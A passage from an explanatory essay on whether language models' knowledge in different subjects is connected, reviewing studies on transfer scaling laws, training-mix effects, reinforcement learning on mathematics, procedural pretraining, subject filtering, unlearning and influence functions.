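This evidence counts most against the strong form of the connectedness hypothesis, which claims in part that learning one subject helps more with others as parameter count grows. If a small network can use facts from a separate store, the links between those facts don't require a large reasoning network. Science scores also rose at a fixed size, which weakens any argument that better reasoning implies more stored knowledge. The evidence doesn't test the strong form's other claim, that top performance in one subject requires breadth, because the networks with separate stores learned from text on all kinds of subjects.

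The weak form can still be true if rare facts are moved to a separate store, because moving them doesn't remove general principles from the network. A network might learn from chemistry how enzymes break down drugs and use this in pharmacology, even if thousands of individual doses are stored elsewhere. Both the weak and middle forms concern what a model learns from each subject, regardless of where that knowledge is stored.

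Apple's results count slightly against the middle form, in which most subjects help most others. The small network fetched blocks from only one branch of the topic tree, yet came within a point of the larger model on specific knowledge. If most answers depended on details from distant subjects, its score should have dropped more without the other branches. The evidence is only slight because the main network had already learned from every branch, and a trivia question usually needs only one fact. The fish-oil discovery would be a harder case, because a network asked about Raynaud's syndrome might fetch the blocks on circulation but not those on fish oil.

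## Does training on one subject improve performance in another?

The most direct way to look for links between subjects is to train a model on one and test it on another. Such experiments have found transfer, much of it from computer code and mathematics. But models also improve after training on nested brackets and sorted lists, which contain no knowledge of the world. Transfer between two subjects therefore doesn't prove that their content is linked.

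### Effective data transferred

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, on text of many kinds, and fine-tuning is shorter further training on chosen material. At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pre-training on English helps a model learn the programming language Python. They trained some models only on Python, and others on English and then Python. For each model that had started with English, they worked out how much extra Python a Python-only model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed this formula:

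D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. The fitted values are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. These exponents are not the ones in the Chinchilla formula. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters. The measured value was nearer 300 million, so the fit is rough. For a model ten times larger, D_T is 2.4 times as large, because 10^0.38 is 2.4.

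This seems to support the first claim in the strong form of the connectedness hypothesis, that training on one subject helps more with another as models get larger. However, D_T compares pre-training on English with no pre-training, so it includes everything that any rich text would have taught. By contrast, T, defined earlier, compares training on one subject with training on an equal amount of other text.

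Hernandez and colleagues came closer to that comparison with a second set of models, pre-trained on equal parts English and code in languages other than Python. The fit gave k = 210,000, α = 0.096 and the same β of 0.38. With 300,000 characters of Python, this mixture transfers about 3.8 times as much effective data as English alone. Because β is the same, that ratio does not change with model size. The general benefit of pre-training did increase with size, but the shared-machinery explanation predicts that too.

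Web text contains some Python, which could have produced these results without any transfer. Before fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if Python had made up 0.3% of their pre-training text, so the team added that much Python to the pre-training data. If the Python already in the web text had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit came from other text.

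Pre-training could also hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, models with about 1 million parameters did better if they had not first been trained on English. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the early training seems to leave the network less able to adapt.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on five kinds of material. For each, he estimated a "transfer gap", a penalty that fine-tuning can reduce but that would remain even after unlimited pre-training. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented universe. The encyclopedia's large gap makes sense, because nobody can work out invented facts from real ones. But a cat's genome had a gap of only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to the genome having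 little structure that a model can learn. A small gap can therefore mean either that pre-training helps a lot or that there is little to learn.

### Domain-aware scaling laws

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked at many kinds of text at once. They collected 52 open models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had published what went into the training data. They divided that data into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web pages. They then tested the models on 11 benchmarks and fitted a modified Chinchilla formula to each:

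L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) × (u₁D)^(−γ₁u₁) × … × (u₈D)^(−γ₈u₈)

Here u₁ is the first domain's share of the training text, and γ₁ is that domain's coefficient for the benchmark. If every coefficient is zero, this is the Chinchilla formula. If a model trains on a single domain, the data term becomes B/D^(β+γ), so a positive coefficient makes the loss fall faster as text is added. In a mixture, each domain changes the exponent by its coefficient times its share. For example, a domain with a coefficient of 0.5 that supplies a tenth of the text adds 0.05 to the exponent.

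The table gives the coefficients for three of the benchmarks and seven of the domains. HumanEval tests models on writing short Python programs, GSM8K on solving school arithmetic word problems, and IFEval on following instructions such as a word limit.

| Training text | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
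| Science | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Web pages | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Mathematics and code are the only domains in the table with positive coefficients for all three tests. On MBPP, another programming test, the coefficients are 1.44 for mathematics and 0.59 for code, similar to those for HumanEval. The new formula, which accounts for the mixture, also predicts results much better than the ordinary Chinchilla formula. For models left out of the fit, it explains 92% of the variance in HumanEval results and 88% in MBPP results, compared with 41% and 20% for the Chinchilla formula.

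Hamidieh and colleagues describe the negative coefficients as interference, which is clearest in the effect of books and encyclopedias on programming test performance. But a negative coefficient means loss falls more slowly than the baseline rate, so books may still help a little. The shares of the training data must also add up to 100%, so a model trained on a larger share of books was trained on a smaller share of something else, possibly code.

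Oddly, mathematics has a larger coefficient for programming than code does. This estimate is uncertain partly because mathematics never made up more than a few percent of any model's text, so it rests on small differences. At a share of 3%, mathematics would add only 0.04 to the exponent. The mathematics domain also includes Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical code, so some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to programming may come from that code.

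The team also fitted separate curves to groups of models with different training mixtures. The data exponent for HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 when code was removed. Training on ten times as much text therefore divides the data term by 2.8 with the full mixture, but by only 1.5 without code. This is a large effect, but it mainly confirms that models learn programming from code and provides little evidence about transfer from other subjects.

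### Pairs of domains and a test of the predictions

Two domains might also help more together than their separate effects would suggest. To measure this, Hamidieh and colleagues added a term for each pair that acts like extra text. Its size depends on the amount of text in the scarcer domain, and it is zero if either domain is missing. The strongest pairs were code with science (2.55), code with mathematics (2.40), and questions and answers with web pages (2.39). The clearest negative pair was mathematics with books.

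Similar wording doesn't explain these pair effects. On a scale where 1 means identical average content, code and science scored 0.31, while web pages and books scored 0.50 and showed no pair effect. But the pair terms hardly improved the predictions. The formula explained a median of 90.6% of the variance using each domain separately, and 91.2% with the pair terms added.

Most of this evidence is observational. The 52 models differ in many ways besides their training text, although 30 of them come from a project that varied the text deliberately. The researchers therefore trained small new models on mixtures that their formula predicted would be good or bad for a particular test. They measured the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte of text:

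| Test | Parameters | Predicted good | Balanced | Predicted bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted good mixture beat the bad one in all six comparisons. The balanced mixture, with equal shares of seven domains, came between them, as predicted, in only three. One 150-million-parameter model trained mostly on books and web pages, with only 2% mathematics, did better at arithmetic problems than one whose training data was about 14% mathematics.

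These experiments are a weaker test of transfer than they appear. The good mixture for HumanEval was 50% mathematics and 40% code, while the bad one was 50% books, 40% encyclopedias and only 2% code. The model trained on the good mixture would be better at programming even if mathematics had contributed nothing. A fairer test would keep code at 40% and replace the mathematics with books. IFEval is the closest to a test of transfer, because neither code nor mathematics is about following written instructions. It had the smallest gap between good and bad mixtures at both sizes, about 0.04.

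### Many links or a few strong ones

The middle form of the connectedness hypothesis requires most pairs of subjects to help each other. The results of Hamidieh and colleagues fit the weak form better, because they look more like a few strong links, centred on code and mathematics, among many weak or negative ones.

However, their method would have trouble finding a dense web of small links. It penalises non-zero coefficients, which pushes small effects towards zero. Also, two factors account for 95% of the differences between the training mixtures. One is the amount of code, and the other is the amount of books, science and law, which tended to rise and fall together. With so little independent variation, the data aren't enough to identify dozens of separate links.

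The eight domains are also mostly types of source rather than subjects. A book may be about chemistry or law, and web pages cover many subjects. Even "science" is misleading as a subject label. It has a coefficient of −0.54 for ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, possibly because academic papers rarely explain what children learn. We therefore can't tell from the study whether training on chemistry improves performance in law.

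The analysis also can't show whether transfer grows with model size, because it uses one coefficient for models of all sizes. In a fit to only the 28 larger models, the 13 strongest coefficients kept their signs. Model size therefore doesn't seem to reverse which domains help, but it could change how much they help.

*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (Lee, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between every pair of six kinds of medical scan. The researchers trained each network to fill in hidden parts of one kind of scan, then tested it on all six. They expressed transfer as an exchange rate. If the rate from CT to MRI is 0.5, then 1,000 CT scans improve MRI performance as much as 500 MRI scans would.

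The rate from abdominal CT to abdominal MRI was 0.56, but only 0.42 in the other direction. The rate from abdominal CT to PET scans of the head and neck was 0.04. Lee and colleagues describe abdominal CT as a hub, which helps several other kinds of scan, and head-and-neck PET as an island, which gets almost no help from the others. In the training mixture they calculated to be best overall, more than half of the scans were of the island type, because no other kind of scan could substitute for them.

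The experiment shows that transfer can be strong between some pairs and almost absent between others, even within one branch of medicine. However, it used scans rather than text, and these rates include general skills such as recognising edges. If subjects in text have the same structure, adding breadth would help a specialist only when it includes subjects that transfer well to the specialty.

### Examples from another domain in the prompt

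A model can also learn from worked examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, gave 12 models examples from one reasoning test and then asked them questions from another. The examples often made models with 3 to 7 billion parameters perform worse and mostly helped those with 12 to 32 billion.

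The table shows the change in percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 models when a program chose examples similar in meaning to the question. ProofWriter and ProntoQA involve deducing conclusions from stated rules, and LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles such as putting objects in order.

| Examples from | Questions from | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
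| ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| GSM8K | LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K | ProntoQA | −6.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | ProofWriter | −6.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The larger models clearly made better use of the examples for LogicalDeduction. With arithmetic examples and questions from ProntoQA or ProofWriter, the main effect of greater size was that the examples stopped lowering scores. Small differences in the table mean little, because the smallest model's score on LogicalDeduction without examples varied from about 56% to 63% between comparisons.

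This is some of the best evidence that larger models benefit more from material in another domain, but it supports the shared-machinery explanation more than connectedness. All six tests in the study involve logic or arithmetic, and the examples contain almost no facts that help answer the questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the structure of the reasoning. In one case, the 27-billion-parameter model skipped a step in a chain of deductions, and an example with a similar chain led it to include it. The study also compares examples from another domain with no examples, so some of the benefit could come from seeing any worked solution.

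### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more probable. They often use mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. Researchers can also easily study transfer this way, by training a model on mathematics alone and testing it on other subjects.

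In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating solutions written by a larger model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 69.2% to 70.0%, while imitation lowered it to 42.3%. The researchers found a similar contrast between the two methods among more than 20 existing models.

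Later results are less favourable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model, with 48,000 problems from the same collection, and also on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
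| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The two models' performance moved in opposite directions on science and tool use. Gemma also improved little at mathematics, so there was less improvement to transfer. The models differed in prior training as well as family, because the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model had only general pre-training.

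Some of the score changes may reflect how a model presents its answers. The two studies tested the same untrained Qwen model on ACPBench, a planning test, and got 10.7% and 54.3%. A difference that large must come from how the studies ran or graded the test. After reinforcement learning, the scores were almost equal, at 65.4% and 66.1%, so the gain was about 55 points in one study and 12 in the other. Losses can be misleading too. After imitation training, both models in the later study scored 0% on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

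The most interesting result for connectedness is that adding code to a model's training improved its mathematics scores. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen model for the same number of steps, but added 5,000 coding problems, which made up about a tenth of the collection. This copy practised less mathematics, yet it scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone, and 31.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 25.2%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the researchers report one training run of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also didn't test a third subject in place of code, which would show whether any variety has this effect.

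Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which methods a model chooses. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. For one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model always used binary search (repeatedly halving the range to search). About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

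In this account, training a model on mathematics makes it use some methods more and others less, which helps in subjects where the more common methods work and hurts in subjects that need the less common ones. For example, a habit of checking every case may help with planning but get in the way of a short, direct reply. This would explain why transfer between subjects is so uneven. Transfer would also come mostly from shared methods, since mathematics problems teach a model little about biology or medicine.

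Two other studies also found little benefit outside mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities better than imitation does, but that the gains beyond mathematics are limited. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), scores for programming and science rose only marginally, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. That decline is the opposite of what we would expect if the benefit to other subjects always grew with model size.

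### Training on data without world knowledge

If shared machinery explains much of this transfer, a model should benefit from data that exercises its general abilities but contains no facts about the world. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* by training models on strings of brackets before training them on English. Every bracket had a partner. In some strings the pairs were nested, as in "( [ ] )", and in others they could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". To predict the next symbol, a model has to remember which brackets are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a long sentence until reaching its verb.

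Training on brackets that could cross worked best. After this training, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the same loss on English with 33% fewer total tokens, including the brackets. In smaller models, a short period of bracket training lowered the loss more than the same amount of extra English did, but too much was harmful. Starting with random strings made the later loss on English worse, so the benefit came from the structure of the brackets, not from extra practice on symbols.

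Hu and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. They identified the heads that a model relied on for brackets, and found that the same heads remained important for grammar after it had learned English.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, extended the idea to code and mathematics. Simple programs generated their data, for example by sorting a list of symbols or removing duplicates. Before moving to real text, the researchers erased what the model had learned about individual symbols, so only its ways of processing them carried over. These are the amounts of ordinary text the prepared models needed to match models without the preparation:

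| Later training text | Text needed |
|---|---|
| English | 55% |
| Code | 67% |
| Mathematics | 86% |

In related experiments, generated data equal to only 0.1 to 0.3% of the ordinary text improved results in all three areas. The largest models tested had 1.3 billion parameters, so the effect at the scale of leading models is unknown.

In tests with very small networks, shuffling the generated sequences removed the benefit, which again suggests that the benefit comes from their structure. Different sequences also improved different skills. Training on brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%, while another type of data was better for addition. The shared machinery therefore seems to consist of many separate skills, like the overlapping skills in Thomson's model of test scores.

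These results make other transfer experiments harder to interpret. If training on contracts improves a model's code, the cause may be something specific to law, or it may only be practice at tracking definitions, which artificial data could also provide. Knowing which part of the network changed doesn't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues found that the benefit for English came mainly through the layers that many researchers believe store facts, even though the generated data contained no facts about the world.

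General skills of this kind may still account for only part of the transfer from real text. If a model needs 55% as much English, each token of English is in effect worth 1.8 tokens. In the Python example, pre-training on English made each character of Python worth several hundred. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Python models had very little Python to learn from and much longer pre-training. English also teaches a model the words that programmers use in comments and variable names. Brackets can't teach this specific content, but learning it is very different from using knowledge of one field to reason about another.

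## What is lost elsewhere when one subject is left out of training?

To test for links between subjects, developers can remove the text they can find on one subject before training, which is called data filtering, and compare the resulting model with one trained on everything. This test is more direct than comparing existing models. Other text usually replaces what was removed, so the test also comes close to the definition of transfer given earlier.

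Training a model without one subject can show whether it becomes worse at others. If biology or law relies on medical knowledge, a model trained without medicine should be worse at that subject. The experiment can also show whether a model can work out the missing subject from related ones, and whether larger models do this better. Most of these experiments come from AI safety research, where researchers want a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge but is otherwise normal.

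### A model without medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to filter out medicine but keep biology. They counted human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, as well as diseases, treatments, drugs and medical devices. They kept non-medical genetics and biochemistry, psychiatry, and public health.

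A small classifier found the medical text. In document filtering, the researchers dropped every page it classified as medical. In token filtering, they kept the pages and filtered individual tokens, so a page about a hydroponic farm might lose only a phrase about salmonella. The stricter version replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which meant the model was neither shown the token nor trained to predict it.

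The largest models trained without medicine scored around chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests in the other sciences or in non-scientific subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

The models' written answers suggest that they could reconstruct very little. When asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models wrote about low temperatures.

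### A 7,000-fold loss of efficiency

Rathi and Radford also express the damage as lost computation. They take a filtered model's loss on medical articles and estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it with token filtering, and about one thirtieth with document filtering.

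These figures can be converted to model sizes, because at 20 training tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the parameter count. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so on medical text the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was no better than an ordinary model with about 22 million. The document-filtered model matched an ordinary one with about 330 million.

The two methods differ so much because a lot of medical text appears in pages about other subjects. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. A document-filtered model is therefore still trained on a good deal of medical text, and its better results don't necessarily mean that it derived medical knowledge from biology.

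Under both methods, the loss of efficiency grew with model size. Filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so they fell further behind. If size allowed a model to work out medicine from biology, chemistry and everyday language, the gap should have narrowed.

The 7,000-fold figure probably overstates the difference in understanding. A token-filtered model was never trained to predict medical words, so it gives them very low probabilities even where it might understand the topic. The factor also grows partly because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last, so it would grow even if the gap in loss stayed constant. The exam scores avoid both problems, but they can't show a trend because the smaller models were too weak to take the exams even with medicine in their training data.

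### Other subjects left out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. They removed text on areas of biology that could help someone cause serious harm. Their stronger filter dropped every page that contained several terms from a list, removing about 8% of pages, including harmless ones. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

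The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics that came without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss in unrelated abilities. Their tests covered 53 school and university subjects, including law, history and philosophy, as well as physical common sense and reading comprehension. The filtered models could also answer questions on the removed topics when given a passage containing the answer. They therefore didn't need training on a subject to read about it, which fits the shared-machinery explanation.

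Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models without various combinations of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At 800 million parameters, the filtered models did as well on general text as the model trained on everything had after 99% of its training. But the four subjects together had only 1% as much text as the rest of the training data, so leaving out even a very useful subject might have had little visible effect.

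The same pattern appears outside language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving out the viral proteins changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size. The gap in loss on viral proteins grew as the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

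All this counts against the middle form of the connectedness hypothesis, in which most pairs of subjects help each other. Models can apparently learn law and history without training on medicine, but these experiments don't test the reverse.

### Losses that test scores can miss

Broad test scores can hide damage to a single subject. If a filtered model lost five points in one related subject, such as nutrition, its average over 53 subjects would fall by only about 0.1 points. Models can also gain points on multiple-choice tests by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their test of the removed topics, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but ordinary benchmarks may contain similar clues.

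Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a more sensitive measure, the loss on the words of the correct answer. They removed medicine from models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. In some models they also used suppression, which means actively training against a subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical pages. The table shows how much the loss on correct answers rose in the largest models, compared with a model trained on everything:

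| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 |

Filtering medical documents out of the training data reduced the typical probability of each token in a correct answer by 72% in medicine, 36% in biology and 3% in general subjects. The loss extended to biology, the subject closest to medicine, but hardly beyond it, as the weak form of the hypothesis would predict. Biology scores on a multiple-choice test could easily stay almost unchanged despite this drop, because the right answer may still be the most probable of the four.

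However, the model may have become worse at biology because biology pages were removed along with the medical ones. To catch 99% of medical pages, Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all the text, and in their test of the filter, more than half of the pages it removed were not medical. Many of those were probably about biology, and losing them would make a model worse at biology even if medical text contributed nothing. A fairer test would remove only the medical pages and keep the biology ones.

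The medical gap in loss under document filtering was also about the same at all four model sizes, between 1.24 and 1.39. So the gap doesn't always widen with size, though the larger models didn't close it either.

### How much can a model rebuild?

Maiwald and colleagues estimated how much size helps with a missing subject by comparing their models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the rank correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 in the unfiltered models. In models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13 to 60%). For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

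About a third of the benefit of model size therefore extended to a kind of protein the models had never seen. Some of this may have come from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in the training data.

Chess shows more clearly what a model can infer. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models to predict moves, using only games in which no king was ever in check. A player in check must respond to it. When the models were first given a position with a check, they ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

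Larger models also inferred more of the rule itself. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions where one move is legal only in the first position and another is legal only in the second. Models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move in both positions 65% of the time at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million. Models trained on ordinary games did so 93 to 97% of the time.

In a related experiment, the researchers took models trained on chess without any practice at replying to check, and taught them either the real rule or a scrambled version. A model starting from scratch needs about the same amount of data to learn either, but these models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much for the scrambled rule as for the real one. A general skill at learning would have helped equally with both, so the rest of chess had taught the models something specific to the real rule.

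This is better evidence of specific help than most transfer experiments provide, and the strong form of the hypothesis predicts the effect of size. But chess is a single small system of rules. A model that knows how every piece moves has most of what it needs to work out which squares are safe for a king, whereas biology doesn't determine medicine in this way.

Marosi and Antal also filtered the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model to cut the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual share. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text. When the Rust text was restored, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Training on the remaining text, which included other programming languages, had prepared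 the model to learn Rust quickly but had not taught it Rust. The experiment did not include a scrambled version of Rust for comparison, so general skill at learning may explain part of the speed.

This kind of preparation can improve even as the gap in performance widens. In chess, the odds an untaught model gave to a legal reply were about 13% of a taught model's odds at an early stage of general progress, and about 1.4% at a later one. Yet the later models needed less data to learn the rule. Marosi and Antal argue that this accounts for the widening gap that Rathi and Radford found in medicine. If they are right, the widening gap shows that size doesn't make up for missing text, but the neighbouring subjects may still contribute something.

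Roland and colleagues also saw the gap widen in models with up to 5 billion parameters, and they speculate that the reason is simpler. Small models may learn mostly generic features of language, which any text can teach. Larger models may learn more that is specific to each subject, which a filtered model can't get from other text.

### Small models and separable subjects

The largest models in these studies have about 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. A model that learned medicine this way would be learning efficiently from medical text rather than working medicine out from biology, but its test scores could look the same.

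A much stronger reasoner might also recover more of the missing subject. The models trained without medicine were too weak to reason at length about anything. A leading model that knew chemistry and biology but no medicine might work out why a drug that prevents clots makes surgery riskier, but it couldn't deduce the drug's brand name or the result of a clinical trial. How much it could recover would depend on how much of medicine follows from general principles.

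The results also depend on which subjects were removed. Researchers mostly removed subjects that developers might want to leave out, and other subjects are likely to need those less. Medicine is easy to find because its vocabulary is distinctive, and few other subjects use it. Mathematics would be much harder to remove without affecting other subjects. In the study by Hamidieh and colleagues, it was among the most helpful kinds of text, along with code, whose removal slowed progress at programming. None of the filtering studies removed mathematics, so they provide little evidence about the subjects that others are most likely to rely on.

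### Overlapping storage and dependence

Removing a subject after training, which researchers call unlearning, is much harder than leaving it out. Marosi and Antal trained chess models to reply to check and then trained them to stop doing it well. When they resumed ordinary training but left out replies to check, the skill returned almost completely within 12 steps. Models that had never learned the skill hardly changed. The unlearning had evidently hidden the skill but left most of it in the network.

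This difficulty is better evidence of overlapping storage than of subjects depending on one another. As explained in the earlier discussion of superposition, a network can store many features in the same parameters. Changing the parameters that hold medicine therefore also disturbs whatever else they hold, while gentler changes leave traces of medicine behind. Similarly, if two phone numbers are written on top of each other, rubbing one out will smudge the other, even though knowing one doesn't help anyone work out the other.

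Dependence means that a model needs one subject to learn or use another. To test for it, a developer has to leave the first subject out of training from the start, so that nothing has to be removed later. Damage from unlearning or from pruning a general model can't show whether one subject depends on another.

Glarou and Jaggi's suppression experiments show how much the method of removal matters. In one experiment, they suppressed the same medical pages in two small models, but changed how the training algorithm kept running averages of its past corrections to the parameters. When ordinary training and suppression had separate averages, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 0.57. When the two shared averages, it rose by 25.6, more than the loss on medical articles did. The loss on general text was almost the same in both models. How much biology depends on medicine can't have differed between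 the models, so the method of suppression caused nearly all the extra damage.

Developers can also prevent much of the overlap. Roland and colleagues gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp a small module each, and trained the model so that text on one of these subjects never changed the modules for the other three. Switching off a module removed about as much of the subject as data filtering would have, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) similarly reserved part of a network trained on Wikipedia for biology, then set that part to zero after training. The method slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6%.

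Roland and colleagues caution that two abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap substantially, as physics and calculus probably do. Even if a model kept them in different modules, it might be unable to do much physics with the calculus module switched off.

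## Do larger models join up what they learned separately?

If larger models are better because their knowledge is connected, they should store related knowledge in a shared form, so that training on one text changes their answers about another. They should also be better than smaller models at combining facts learned from different documents.

Larger models share more of what they learn, but the best evidence is for sharing across languages rather than across subjects. Models have been surprisingly bad at combining facts. Different training, more computation and written reasoning have most clearly helped, while the evidence that extra parameters help is much weaker.

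### Which training passages affect an answer

To find out whether an answer depends on a passage, researchers could retrain the model with an extra copy of that passage and see whether the answer becomes more probable. Doing this for every passage would cost far too much. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the effect with a formula instead:

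influence = −a · H⁻¹p

Here p is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss on the passage would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list a shows the same for the log-probability of the answer, and H is a table describing how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The product −H⁻¹p estimates how the parameters would shift if the passage counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this shift by a gives the resulting change in the answer's log-probability. A passage therefore has a large influence if learning it would also make the answer more probable.

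Grosse and colleagues applied this to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One test was a school problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, a highly influential passage came from a court case about the clips that secure a lift. For the largest, the two most influential passages solved a trigonometry problem and worked out the average number of friends in a group. Another test was Python code for binary search with the variables renamed A, B, C and D. The smallest model's influential passage only repeated some of those letters, while the largest model's included a binary search written in Java.

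The pattern was weaker for simple facts. When the models completed a sentence on how economists measure inflation, the influential passages usually contained the answer, whatever the model's size.

In larger models, English passages also had more influence on prompts in other languages. The researchers took two English prompts, found the ten English passages with the most influence on each, and translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated prompts in the smallest model, but their influence grew gradually with model size.

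These examples are striking but limited evidence. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, and the formula describes small changes to a finished model, so it may miss how abilities form during training. Shared machinery also explains the examples at least as well as connectedness does. A worked trigonometry problem helps with the question about selling clips because both require careful calculation, though the trigonometry problem contains no facts about selling.

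### One fact in several languages

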